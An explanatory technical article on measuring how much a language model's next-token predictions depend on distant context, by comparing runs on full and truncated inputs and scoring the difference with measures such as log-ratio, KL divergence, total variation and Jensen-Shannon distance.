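# Measuring how much a language model's predictions depend on distant context by comparing full and truncated inputs

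## What the comparison measures and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Many models in 2026 can process a whole novel at once, but a given prediction may depend on a sentence two hundred pages back or only on the last few words. To find out which, researchers run the same model twice, once on all the preceding text and once on only the last part of it, and measure how much the two predictions differ.

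Take a story in which Mara hides a key in the barn. Many pages later the text reads "She went back to fetch it from the", and the model has to predict the next word. The last 32 tokens (about two dozen words) mention neither the key nor the barn.

| Next word | Probability with the full story | Probability with the last 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| barn | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| house | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| car | 0.1 | 0.7 |

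Both columns come from the same model and differ only in whether the input includes the distant text, so the shift from "barn" to "car" shows how much this prediction depended on that text.

### Tokens, probabilities and perplexity

A program called a tokenizer splits a language model's input into tokens. Common words are single tokens, rarer words become several tokens, and punctuation marks are separate tokens. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) count about 1.33 tokens per English word in *You don't need long context*.

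At each position the model produces a next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, with the probabilities summing to one. The Mara example simplifies this by dividing all the probability among three words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that a program generates text by picking a token from the distribution, appending it to the input and running the model again. The model also produces these distributions for existing text, where one can look up the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next.

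Researchers usually take the logarithm of that figure, the log-probability. It is zero when the token is certain and falls as the token becomes less probable. For barn, it is ln 0.7 = −0.36 with the full story and ln 0.1 = −2.30 with the last 32 tokens. The gap of 1.95 is the logarithm of 7, because barn is seven times as probable with the full story. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. The model's loss on a token, which training is designed to reduce, is the log-probability of the actual next token with its sign reversed.

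Perplexity condenses the losses over a text of *n* tokens into one number:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position *i* and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally probable tokens. Lower is better. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities are hard to compare between models with different tokenizers, a problem that does not arise when one model processes both inputs. Researchers also use the term loosely. In *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) print the formula without the exponential, so the figures they call perplexity may be average losses.

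### How distant text can reach a prediction

The context limit, or context window size, is the largest number of tokens a model can process in one run. Early language models handled a few tokens or a few dozen (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling*), so they could not use a passage ten pages back. Belcak and colleagues list recent models with limits from 200,000 to 1.05 million tokens. For comparison, *War and Peace* is about 753,000 tokens long.

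Nearly all of these models are transformers, and a transformer draws on earlier text through attention. Inside the network each token has a vector, a list of numbers that represents it in its setting. At each layer the model compares the current token's vector with the vectors of the tokens before it, turns the similarity scores into positive weights that sum to one, and adds up the vectors in proportion to those weights. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their textbook, give the simplified form

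$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is now the vector of token *j*, $\alpha_{ij}$ its weight and $a_i$ the result at position *i*. A large weight on "barn" could carry the hiding place forward to the words "from the", however many pages lie between. Some models limit this reach in part of the network: Gemma 4 31B, for instance, mixes layers that look back only 1,024 tokens with layers that cover the whole input.

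### The comparison in four steps

1. Build two inputs that end at the same point. The full context is all the text before the token to predict, up to the model's limit. The short window is the last *K* tokens of that text, with *K* = 32 in the Mara example.
2. Run the model on each input and record the two next-token distributions.
3. Reduce the pair to one score. The score may follow only the actual next token, such as the rise in the log-probability of barn, or it may compare the distributions as wholes, for instance by their Jensen-Shannon distance.
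4. Set a threshold. If the score exceeds it, flag the token as a long-context token, meaning one whose prediction depended on text outside the short window.

*Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) follows this outline with a window of 32 tokens and a single distance. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the truncation as a causal intervention. The short window serves as the counterfactual, the input as it would have been without the distant text, and the difference estimates the effect of that text on one prediction. This is better evidence than attention weights alone, because standard attention gives every earlier token some positive weight, including tokens whose removal would not change the prediction.

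The term "short prefix" often causes confusion. Vakilian and colleagues use it for the last 32 tokens of the text, although their paper's table of notation calls such a stretch a suffix. The word "prefix" comes from the habit, which Jurafsky and Martin share, of calling everything before the predicted word its "context or prefix". A short prefix of Mara's story is therefore "She went back to fetch it from the" and a few words before that, not the opening pages. What counts as short also varies. Belcak and colleagues count contexts of 16,000 to 50,000 tokens as short, though these are longer than many complete stories.

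Published novels contain cases much like Mara's. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) gives an example from *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, in which the name Melquíades reappears after 10,000 tokens. A model with an 8,000-token context no longer has the earlier mentions in its input, while one with a 32,000-token context does. The loss on "Mel", the first token of the name, is 4.84 with the shorter context and 3.76 with the longer one, or probabilities of about 0.008 and 0.023. The earlier mentions nearly triple the probability but still leave it low. Dependence on distant text is a matter of degree, and a prediction can depend on that text without being confident.

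Helm and colleagues sort tokens by how confidently the model predicts them with each reach:

| Confidence with the longer context | Confidence with the shorter context | Their name for the token | Their example |
|---|---|---|---|
| higher | higher | easy | "ades", the end of the name |
| higher | lower | long-range dependency | "Mel" |
| lower | higher | learnable | "inspired" |
| lower | lower | hard | "one" |

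The label "learnable" reflects their purpose, which is to choose the tokens that training should emphasize. For measuring dependence, that row holds the cases in which more text made the prediction worse. For example, if Mara's story had continued with "car", the distant text would have lowered the probability of the actual next word from 0.7 to 0.1, and the prediction would have depended on that text just as much as before.

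### Why context limits and average perplexity leave the question open

A context limit is the maximum amount of text a model can accept. Attention makes every token within the limit available, but training determines the weights, and the design doesn't guarantee that a useful passage will receive enough weight to change a prediction. A model that ignored the first half of Mara's story would still run without an error and produce a grammatical word, "car". Sun and colleagues raised this doubt in the title of *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021). *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) similarly distinguishes a model's nominal context length from its effective one.

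Helm and colleagues suspect that ordinary training contributes to models' weak use of distant context because it gives every token the same weight in the loss. If nearby words are enough to predict most tokens, a model can reduce its loss a great deal without learning to use distant words.

Developers have often reported low perplexity on long documents as evidence that a model handles them, but Hu and colleagues object that a model could reach a low perplexity on a book while using only nearby tokens at every step. Fang and colleagues attribute this problem to perplexity's averaging over tokens, and illustrate it with LongEval, a test in which the model must find a number filed under a label in a long record. Most of the expected answer repeats the wording of the question, which a model can do without consulting the record. It needs the record only for the number, which is a small part of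 the answer.

An average can hide large changes in a few predictions. Suppose that a passage of 1,000 tokens contains ten like "barn", whose probability falls from 0.7 to 0.1 when the distant text is removed, and that the other 990 have a probability of 0.5 with either input. Perplexity is 1.99 with the full context and 2.03 with the short window, a difference of two per cent, although ten tokens have lost six sevenths of their probability. Gains and losses can also cancel. If the actual next word is "barn" at one such point and "car" at another, the distant text raises the first log-probability by 1.95 and lowers the second by the same amount, so the average does not change.

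The first half of this argument holds only if few tokens need distant text. If a long document slightly raised the probability of many tokens, the average would reflect it. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) examines this by tracking how the predicted probabilities of different kinds of token change as the context grows. Scoring each token separately avoids having to assume beforehand how many tokens need distant text.

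### Three questions about the same two distributions

At a minimum, the comparison directly measures whether a model's prediction changes when the distant text is missing. Each result applies to one model, one text and one window length. In Mara's case, the prediction changes.

Some researchers want to study language rather than a model, so they ask whether the text itself requires the distant passage. Vakilian and colleagues ask how much local context natural language needs, using language models as "statistical oracles", or stand-ins for a very good reader. In one of their measurements, they keep only the cases in which the model predicts the next token correctly and confidently, so that they don't mistake its errors for properties of the text. Conclusions about the text are less reliable when the model is a poor stand-in. A weak model that failed to use the opening of Mara's story would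 give "car" a probability of 0.7 with both inputs, and the score would be zero, even though any human reader would need the opening to know where she is going.

How much context a prediction needs also depends on what counts as correct. Vakilian and colleagues give an example in which the original text continues with "neighbour". The model fails with the shortest context, produces "friend" with a longer one, and produces "neighbour" only with the longest. "Friend" fits the sentence just as well, so the longest context is necessary only if the model must predict the author's exact word rather than any sensible one.

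The third question is whether the model uses the distant text correctly, which a large score does not show. If the story is changed so that Mara moves the key from the barn to the house halfway through, well outside the short window, and the model's probabilities stay the same, the model still gives "barn" a probability of 0.7 with the full story. Any score that compares the two whole distributions is unchanged, and the prediction depends on the distant text as much as before. But the prediction is now wrong, because the model has relied on the first hiding place and missed the second. A score based only on the actual next word, now "house", would be zero, because "house" has a probability of 0.2 with either input.

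Fang and colleagues address part of this problem by also checking how probable the actual next token is under the full context, which screens out tokens that the model predicts badly even with all the text. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) makes a finer distinction between retrieving the relevant evidence from a long input and using it to solve a problem. A model might be able to quote the sentence in which Mara moves the key and still predict "barn". We need to know where the key is to judge whether the model used the story correctly.

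## Running the model on the full text and on a shortened one

Researchers remove the distant text in one of two ways. They can delete it and run the model on only the last *K* tokens, which is how Fang and colleagues define their short context. They can also mask it, which means keeping the whole text in the input but setting the attention weights on the distant tokens to zero. Vakilian and colleagues use masking to search for the shortest window that still gives the right prediction, because it leaves every token's position number unchanged.

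For Mara's story, deletion produces a 32-token input that ends with "She went back to fetch it from the". Masking keeps the input as long as the story but is meant to let only those 32 tokens affect the prediction. Whether it succeeds depends on how the researcher builds the mask.

### How distant text leaks through a mask

The simplest mask hides the distant text only from the last position, where the model makes its prediction. The distant text can still influence the prediction indirectly, because every other position still attends to the whole story. In the first layer, the vector for "it" can take in information about the key and the barn. In the second layer, the last position gets that information by attending to "it".

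In *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, Ryan Kim (2026) trained models with two separate stacks of layers, one that processes the context and one that reads the results and makes predictions. Limiting the prediction stack to the nearest 64 positions raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.40 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). But the context stack had no such limit, so the 64 vectors that the prediction stack read could still contain information from much earlier text. The increase may therefore understate how much these models depend on text more than 64 tokens back.

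A mask also has to start at the bottom layer. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, replaced the vectors of earlier tokens with random ones at a chosen layer, in four models and on four tasks. Performance often hardly changed when that layer was in the top 30 to 50 per cent, but it could fall to chance level when the layer was lower. The last position has apparently collected most of what it needs from earlier tokens by the upper layers, so a mask that began there would remove little of their influence.

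A more thorough design is the sliding mask, which limits every position in every layer to a window of *w* tokens: itself and the *w* − 1 tokens before it. *You Only Cache Once* (2024) gives the rule that position *i* attends to position *j* only if *i* − *w* < *j* ≤ *i*. The attraction of this mask is that a single pass yields a short-window prediction at every position in the text. It leaks as well, though more slowly:

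1. After the first layer, the vector at position *i* can contain information from as far back as position *i* − (*w* − 1).
2. In the second layer, position *i* attends to position *i* − (*w* − 1), whose vector already contains information from another *w* − 1 positions back. The reach is now 2(*w* − 1).
3. Every further layer adds *w* − 1, so after *L* layers

$$\text{reach} = L(w-1)$$

With *w* = 3 and two layers, for example, position 10 attends to position 8, whose vector contains information from position 6, four tokens before position 10. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) rounds the reach to *Lw*. In a model with 32 layers, a mask 32 tokens wide has a reach of 992 tokens, almost the length of the 1,000-token documents that Vakilian and colleagues use for part of their work. The formula gives the greatest possible distance but doesn't measure how much information survives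 so many steps.

Kim also applied a sliding mask to an ordinary 12-layer transformer. Limiting every layer to the nearest 64 positions, without retraining, raised the loss by about 0.36 nats per token, which multiplies perplexity by 1.44. This may understate the value of text more than 64 tokens back, because the mask's reach across all layers is 12 × 63 = 756 tokens, so some of that text could still affect the predictions. It may also overstate that value, because the model was not trained with such a mask and the disturbance may have caused some of the increase. To test this, Kim replaced the distant vectors with average ones instead of hiding them. The loss rose even more, by 0.52 and 0.62 nats in two trained copies of the model. That makes it less likely that masking itself caused the increase, although average vectors are unfamiliar to the model too.

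A mask with a fixed boundary hides everything before the window from every position inside it, in every layer, so attention cannot carry information from the distant text into any vector in the window. However, the boundary is right for only one prediction, so the next token needs a new boundary and a new run.

Even this mask fails on some recent models that combine attention with recurrent layers. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists several such models, including Kimi K3 and Nemotron-3-Ultra. A recurrent layer compresses the text so far into a fixed-size state, which it updates token by token, and blocking attention doesn't remove the distant text from that state. The distant text can therefore still have a large effect on predictions. Shen and colleagues trained a small hybrid model to copy five digits across a gap of 64 or 8,192 spaces,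 and its recurrent layers contributed more to the copying than its attention layers, even across the longer gap. Deleting the distant text is safer for hybrid models, because the recurrent state then starts out empty.

### What deletion changes besides the text

Deleting the distant text ensures that the model cannot use any information from it, but deletion also has side effects that can change a prediction even when that text contained nothing useful.

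Shortening the text changes the position numbers of the remaining tokens. The last word of Mara's unfinished sentence might be token 50,000 in the full story and token 32 after deletion. Researchers can control for this by keeping the original position numbers or by using a fixed-boundary mask. *Polynomial Context-Truncation Sensitivity in Autoregressive Language Models* (Munsik Kim, 2026) compared full and truncated inputs on four models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The difference between the predictions shrank as the window grew, and a version of the test that preserved the positions confirmed that position numbering did not cause this pattern.

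Deleting the distant context lowers the position number of every remaining token by the same amount, but this hardly matters for many current models. The Llama and Qwen families use rotary position embeddings, in which position affects an attention score only through the distance between two tokens. Deletion leaves those distances unchanged, so it should give the same prediction as a fixed-boundary mask, apart from rounding. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position do need the control.

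A window of exactly 32 tokens will usually begin partway through a sentence, and sometimes partway through a word. The model then receives a fragment such as "of the ladder, and she", which is rare at the start of a text. To control for this, one can extend the window back to the start of the sentence, or repeat the measurement with slightly different starting points and check that the score stays about the same. It also helps to cut the list of tokens rather than the written text, because a tokenizer may split a broken first word differently when it processes the fragment separately.

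Inputs to many models normally begin with a special start-of-text token, and deleting the opening of the story removes it too. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ran Gemma 7B with and without this token. Without it, attention spread much more evenly over the text, and changing a single word had a larger effect on the vectors of other words. They also found that models trained with the token always in first position perform worse without it.

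The control is to put the start token back at the front of the shortened text if the model normally uses one. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that open models follow no consistent practice. Its experiments suggest that either choice works in training. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, models trained with and without the token scored 47.80 and 47.88 per cent. For the comparison, both inputs should follow the practice the model was trained with.

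**Missing attention sinks.** The first token matters so much because each attention head's weights must sum to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. Each layer has several of these heads, which compute separate sets of weights. In most models the unneeded weight goes to the first token or the first few, which researchers call attention sinks. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80 per cent of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B went to the start-of-text token. In one head of Gemma 7B that they examined, attending to this token changes almost nothing because the vector the head takes from it is very small.

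*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that perplexity rises steeply when a sliding mask moves past these tokens. Each token's weight is its score divided by the sum of all the scores, and the sinks supply a large part of that sum, so without them the weights on the remaining tokens become much too large. Making the first tokens visible again brings perplexity back to about its former level. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* describes a simple version of this remedy, in which the first four tokens stay visible along with the most recent *w* − 4. *SWAA* (2025) also keeps the first few tokens, to reduce the mismatch between the attention patterns in training and in use.

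Deletion is less vulnerable than a sliding mask. The first remaining token has nothing before it, so it can become the new sink. But it is now an ordinary word doing the job of a special token, and some effect on the prediction may remain. Munsik Kim's measurements are consistent with this. With plain truncation, doubling the window reduced the difference from the full-context prediction by about 26 per cent. When the first tokens of the text stayed visible, the reduction was about 34 per cent. (These figures follow from the exponents of 0.44 and 0.6 that Kim fitted to the two curves.)

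The first tokens of a document can contain useful content, though, which could also explain that result and is a reason to be careful about keeping them in the shortened text. If Mara's story were titled "The Barn", keeping its first four tokens would put the answer in the short window. A start-of-text token is the better control for models that have one, because it has no content of its own.

The size of the effect depends on the model, so a correction may matter a great deal for one model and little for another. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that gated attention, which lets a head reduce its own output, had cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent.

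### Scoring many tokens in one pass

A full pass gives the model's prediction at every position in a document. Short windows are less convenient, because each token needs a window that ends just before it. For a document of *n* tokens, scoring every token that has at least *K* tokens before it takes *n* − *K* separate runs. Fang and colleagues, who use *K* = 4,096 on documents of up to 32,000 tokens, avoid this by letting a block of neighbouring tokens share one starting point. The length of the block is the stride, *d*, which they set to 1,024. The procedure is as follows:

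1. Run the model on the full document and record the log-probability of each actual token.
2. Take the next block of 1,024 tokens to score.
3. Run the model on the 4,096 tokens before the block followed by the block itself. The block's last token can stay out of the input, since the model only has to predict it, so the input is 5,119 tokens long.
4. Record the log-probabilities of the 1,024 tokens in the block and ignore the predictions for the 4,096 tokens before it.
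5. Move forward by 1,024 tokens and repeat until the end of the document.
6. For each token, subtract the short-window log-probability from the full-context one.

In symbols, if *k* numbers the blocks and *i* runs from 0 to *d* − 1 within a block, the short context is

$$s_{kd+i} = (x_{kd-K}, \ldots, x_{kd+i-1})$$

The first token in a block has a window of *K* = 4,096 tokens, and the last has a window of *K* + *d* − 1 = 5,119. Fang and colleagues call this a sliding window algorithm, but it is unrelated to the sliding mask. Each pass starts from a newly cut piece of text, so text before the cut cannot leak into the result as it does with the mask.

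For a document of 32,768 tokens, the saving is as follows:

| | One pass per token | Stride of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Short passes | 28,672 | 28 |
| Tokens processed in them | about 117 million | about 143,000 |
| Window length | 4,096 | 4,096 to 5,119 |

The stride reduces the number of tokens to process by a factor of about 800, which makes the remaining computation comparable to that of the full pass. The 28 short passes process 4.4 times as many tokens as the full pass but need only about two thirds as many comparisons between tokens, because tokens in a short input have fewer tokens before them.

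The drawback is that the windows vary in length. Suppose the 100th and 900th tokens in a block each depend on a sentence 4,500 tokens back. The 100th token's window is 4,195 tokens long and leaves the sentence out, so the token may get a high score. The 900th token's window is 4,995 tokens long and includes the sentence, so its score may be close to zero. This matters little for a rough test of whether a token depends on text several thousand tokens away. With *K* = 32 it would ruin the measurement, because a stride of 1,024 would produce windows ranging from 32 to 1,055 tokens. Very short windows need a very short stride or one pass per token.

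### What the second run costs

A single pass over 32 tokens is cheap. Vakilian and colleagues timed it on three Qwen2.5 models, with full contexts of 100 to 6,000 tokens:

| Model size (parameters) | Extra time per prediction |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35–40 ms |
| 7 billion | 37–41 ms |
| 14 billion | 58–67 ms |

The shortened input always has 32 tokens, so running the model on it takes about the same time however long the full text is. This is over 90 per cent of the time of the full pass when the text has 100 tokens, and 6 to 8 per cent when it has 6,000. Comparing the two distributions afterwards takes under 1 per cent of the time of a forward pass.

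These percentages apply only if the program is running the full pass anyway, as it does when it generates text. If it has to repeat the full pass just for the measurement, the total computation roughly doubles. The percentages also seem too low for long answers. During generation, a program normally stores the vectors it has already computed and processes only one new token at each step. From the second generated token onwards, a 32-token pass is therefore likely to take up much more than 6 to 8 per cent of the time. The short pass cannot reuse the stored vectors, because they come from the full pass and already contain information from the distant text.

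Scoring whole documents takes more computation. Fang and colleagues use a separate model, the evaluator, to decide which tokens depend on distant text, and then calculate the tested model's perplexity on those tokens only. For Mistral-7B, calculating ordinary perplexity took an average of 2.8 seconds per document. Adding the comparison increased this to 11.3 seconds with an 8-billion-parameter evaluator and 56.4 seconds with a 72-billion-parameter one. The evaluator needs to process each document only once, though, since researchers can save its list of tokens and use it to test other models. When the comparison is used during training, it adds computation to every step.

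### What access the comparison needs

Deleting text requires only control over the input, but masking it or changing position numbers requires access to the model's internals, which in practice means a model whose weights are public.

The score determines which probabilities the model has to return. Fang and colleagues' score needs only the log-probability of the actual next token from each run. A score that compares whole distributions needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000. Vakilian and colleagues reduce this number by nucleus filtering, which keeps only the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, 0.9 in most of their experiments.

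A researcher can't compute either kind of score directly from a closed model that returns only text. Some services also return the probabilities of the few most probable tokens, which are enough in some cases. Suppose a service returns the top two for Mara's story. With the full story they are "barn" and "house", and with the last 32 tokens they are "car" and "house". The probabilities in each pair add up to 0.9, so the researcher can make the filtered comparison. But because "barn" is missing from the second list, the researcher knows only that its probability there is at most 0.1, which means that the distant text raised its log-probability by at least 1.95. When the model is less certain, it may take hundreds of tokens to reach 0.9, and a short list is then not enough for the filtered comparison either.

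Researchers can instead run an open model on the same text, but the scores then measure how much the open model depends on the distant text. The closed model may depend on it more or less.

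## Scoring the difference between two predictions

A score can compare the probability of a single token under the two predictions, usually the token that comes next, or it can compare the entire next-token distributions. Comparing entire distributions works even when the next token is unknown. In the formulas below, *P* is the next-token distribution with the full context, *Q* is the one with the short window, and *P*(*t*) is the probability of token *t* under *P*.

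### Scores that follow one token

The simplest score is the probability difference, *P*(*t*) − *Q*(*t*), which ranges from −1 to 1. For "barn" it is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Vakilian and colleagues call this difference the long-short probability shift.

The long-short difference (LSD), which Fang and colleagues use, compares logarithms instead:

$$\text{LSD}(t) = \log P(t) - \log Q(t) = \log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

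The LSD depends only on how many times more probable the token becomes with the full text. "Barn" scores ln 7 = 1.95, and so would a token that rose from 0.0001 to 0.0007. The LSD has no fixed limits, but because *P*(*t*) cannot exceed 1, it cannot exceed −log *Q*(*t*). A token that already has a probability of 0.5 in the short window can score at most 0.69. Fang and colleagues look for tokens with an LSD above 2, which rules out every token with a short-window probability above 0.135, however probable it becomes with the full text.

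They add a second condition, on the long-context likelihood (LCL):

$$\text{LCL}(t) = \log P(t)$$

This formula does not use the short window. Requiring a minimum LCL excludes tokens that became many times more probable but are still improbable. Fang and colleagues require an LCL above −2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.135. Vakilian and colleagues, who use the two conditions as a reference for testing their own score, require at least −1, or 0.37.

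The three words in Mara's story give these results:

| Next word | *P* | *Q* | Probability difference | LSD | LCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| barn | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.95 | −0.36 |
| house | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −1.61 |
| car | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.6 | −1.95 | −2.30 |

Log-ratios have the advantage over probability differences that they add up across a phrase. If the text continued with "barn behind the mill", the four words' LSDs would sum to the rise in the log-probability of the whole phrase, provided that the short input kept the same starting point throughout.

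### Scores that compare whole distributions

Averaging the LSD over all possible next tokens, with each token weighted by its full-context probability, gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

For Mara's story this is 0.7 × 1.95 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1.95) = 1.17 nats. If the next word followed the full-context probabilities, a model that used the short-window ones instead would have an average loss 1.17 nats higher. The KL divergence is zero only when the distributions are the same, and it has no upper limit.

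KL divergence is also asymmetric, as *VERaiPHY* (2026), a guide to evaluating machine learning in physics, points out. In Mara's example, both directions give the same value because the probabilities of "barn" and "car" change places. Suppose instead that the short window gives each word 0.5, and the full story gives "barn" 0.99 and "car" 0.01. The divergence of full against short is then 0.64 nats, and that of short against full is 1.61. Full against short is large when distant text introduces words that the short window had almost excluded, while short against full is large when distant text rules out words that the short window favoured. A researcher who reports a KL divergence therefore has to state the direction.

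The KL divergence is infinite if *Q* gives zero probability to a token that has nonzero probability under *P*, because the ratio then has a zero in the denominator. A model's raw output rarely contains an exact zero, but nucleus filtering creates thousands by setting the probability of every token outside the most probable group to zero. Filtering at 0.9 leaves "barn" and "house" in the full-context distribution and "car" and "house" in the short-window one, with probabilities rescaled to 0.778 and 0.222 in each. "Barn" now has a short-window probability of zero, so the KL divergence goes from 1.17 to infinity.

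A common repair is to replace zeros with a small constant, but *A Bounded Measure for Estimating the Benefit of Visualization* (2021) argues that there is no obvious value to use and that different researchers will choose different ones. The choice greatly affects the filtered KL divergence in Mara's story, which is 10.5 nats with a constant of one in a million and 17.7 nats with one in ten billion.

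**Total variation** avoids logarithms altogether:

$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t |P(t) - Q(t)|$$

Total variation distance equals the sum of all the positive probability differences, which in Mara's story is the 0.6 that "barn" gained. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common, and it is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It stays finite when a token has zero probability, and it doesn't depend on a choice of logarithm base.

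**The Jensen-Shannon divergence** keeps the logarithms but compares each distribution with the average of the two, *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2:

$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

In the example, *M* is 0.4 for "barn", 0.2 for "house" and 0.4 for "car". The calculation is as follows:

1. KL(*P* ‖ *M*) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.392 + 0 − 0.139 = 0.253.
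2. KL(*Q* ‖ *M*) has the same value, since "barn" and "car" change places.
3. The divergence is the average of the two, 0.253 nats.
4. The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root, 0.503.

Averaging solves the problem of zeros because *M* is positive wherever *P* or *Q* is. *M* is also at least half of each, so neither *P*/*M* nor *Q*/*M* can exceed 2. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) uses this fact to prove that the divergence is at most log 2, which is 0.693 nats or exactly 1 bit. The divergence reaches this maximum when the distributions share no tokens. The bound on the ratios also limits how much an improbable token can contribute. For example, a token with a probability of 0.001 in one distribution and zero in the other adds less than 0.0004 nats.

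**Overlap of the likely tokens** compares the sets of tokens that survive filtering in each run, ignoring their probabilities. Vakilian and colleagues calculate the share of each set that appears in the other and take the harmonic mean of the two shares, F1. Their score is 1 − F1, so zero means identical sets. In Mara's story, only "house" is in both sets, so both shares are one half and the score is 0.5. *How Much Context Does Natural Language Actually Require?* also uses set overlap, along with a check of whether the prediction is correct.

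Overlap is useful for comparing which words a program might produce, but it can miss a reversal in their probabilities. If the model gave "barn" a probability of 0.7 and "house" 0.2 with the full story, but swapped these probabilities with the short window, both sets would contain the same two words and the score would be zero.

All of these scores treat tokens as unrelated symbols. If the model favours "barn" with the full context and "shed" with the short window, the scores are as high as they would be for "barn" and "car", even though "barn" and "shed" might describe the same building.

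### Why LSDS uses the Jensen-Shannon distance

Vakilian and colleagues define the long-short distribution shift (LSDS) as the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two distributions after filtering, with a short window of 32 tokens:

$$\text{LSDS} = \sqrt{\text{JS}(P_{0.9},\, Q_{0.9})}$$

The subscript marks nucleus filtering at 0.9. The score uses filtered distributions because programs that generate text often sample from them, and it should reflect the words that such a program could produce. Filtering makes the KL divergence impractical, for the reasons above.

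They also want a score that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance between two distributions is never greater than the total distance by way of a third. The Jensen-Shannon divergence does not satisfy it, and *Lectures on Entropy* gives a counterexample that fits Mara's story. Suppose the model is certain of "car" with 32 tokens, evenly divided between "car" and "barn" with 500, and certain of "barn" with the whole story. The divergence between the first and last predictions is 0.693 nats, but the two steps add up to only 0.432. After taking square roots, the direct distance is 0.833 and the two steps add up to 0.929, so the inequality holds.

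This property helps when a researcher compares several window lengths. If extending the window from 32 to 500 tokens moves the prediction by 0.1, and extending it to the full text moves it by another 0.1, the total shift is at most 0.2. The property makes no difference when a researcher checks one comparison against one threshold, because the distance exceeds 0.6 exactly when the divergence exceeds 0.36.

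Total variation is also symmetric, bounded, defined when probabilities are zero and satisfies the triangle inequality, so none of these properties favours the Jensen-Shannon distance over it. The two measures behave differently near zero. If a token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6 at the expense of one other token, total variation is 0.1 and the Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.07. If it rises from 0 to 0.1, total variation is still 0.1 but the Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.19. The Jensen-Shannon distance therefore gives extra weight to words that were impossible without the distant text, such as the name of a character from an earlier chapter. That seems desirable in a test for distant dependence, although Vakilian and colleagues do not make this argument. They cite the distance's wide use in related work and its robustness to noise, and leave a fuller comparison of alternatives to later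 research.

The choice between the two may not matter much in practice. When Vakilian and colleagues searched for the shortest window that reproduces the full-context distribution, total variation and KL divergence produced patterns similar to the Jensen-Shannon distance. The overlap score differed more and tended to give longer windows.

Filtering can exaggerate a tiny change that moves a token across the boundary. Suppose "barn" has a probability of 0.90 with the full context and 0.89 with the short window, and "house" has the remaining probability in each case. The unfiltered distance is 0.01. Filtering at 0.9 keeps only "barn" in the first distribution but both words in the second, which raises the distance to 0.20. Filtering can also hide a change. If both runs give "barn" 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 goes to "house" in one and "car" in the other, the unfiltered distance is 0.26 and the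 filtered distance is zero.

### One prediction, several verdicts

The scores for Mara's story depend on filtering and, for some of them, on the base of the logarithm:

| Score | Unfiltered | Filtered at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, full against short (nats) | 1.17 | infinite |
| Total variation | 0.6 | 0.778 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, natural logarithm | 0.253 | 0.539 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, base 2 | 0.365 | 0.778 |
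| Jensen-Shannon distance, natural logarithm | 0.503 | 0.734 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance, base 2 | 0.604 | 0.882 |
| 1 − F1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Vakilian and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.6 for LSDS on ordinary text. Without filtering, the distance in Mara's story is below that cut-off with natural logarithms and just above it with base 2, so whether the token counts as long-context depends on the base. With filtering, the distance is above the cut-off in either base. Filtering raises the distance here because it removes the small probabilities that made the two distributions overlap, 0.1 for "car" in one and 0.1 for "barn" in the other.

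It is unclear which logarithm base the published cut-off of 0.6 assumes. Vakilian and colleagues say they use natural logarithms for the log-ratio, but they give no base for the distance, and their paper links no code that would show it. The cut-off is 72 per cent of the maximum distance with natural logarithms, where the maximum is 0.833, and 60 per cent with base 2, where it is 1. Anyone who reuses the cut-off should try both bases or, better, set a new one on their own data.

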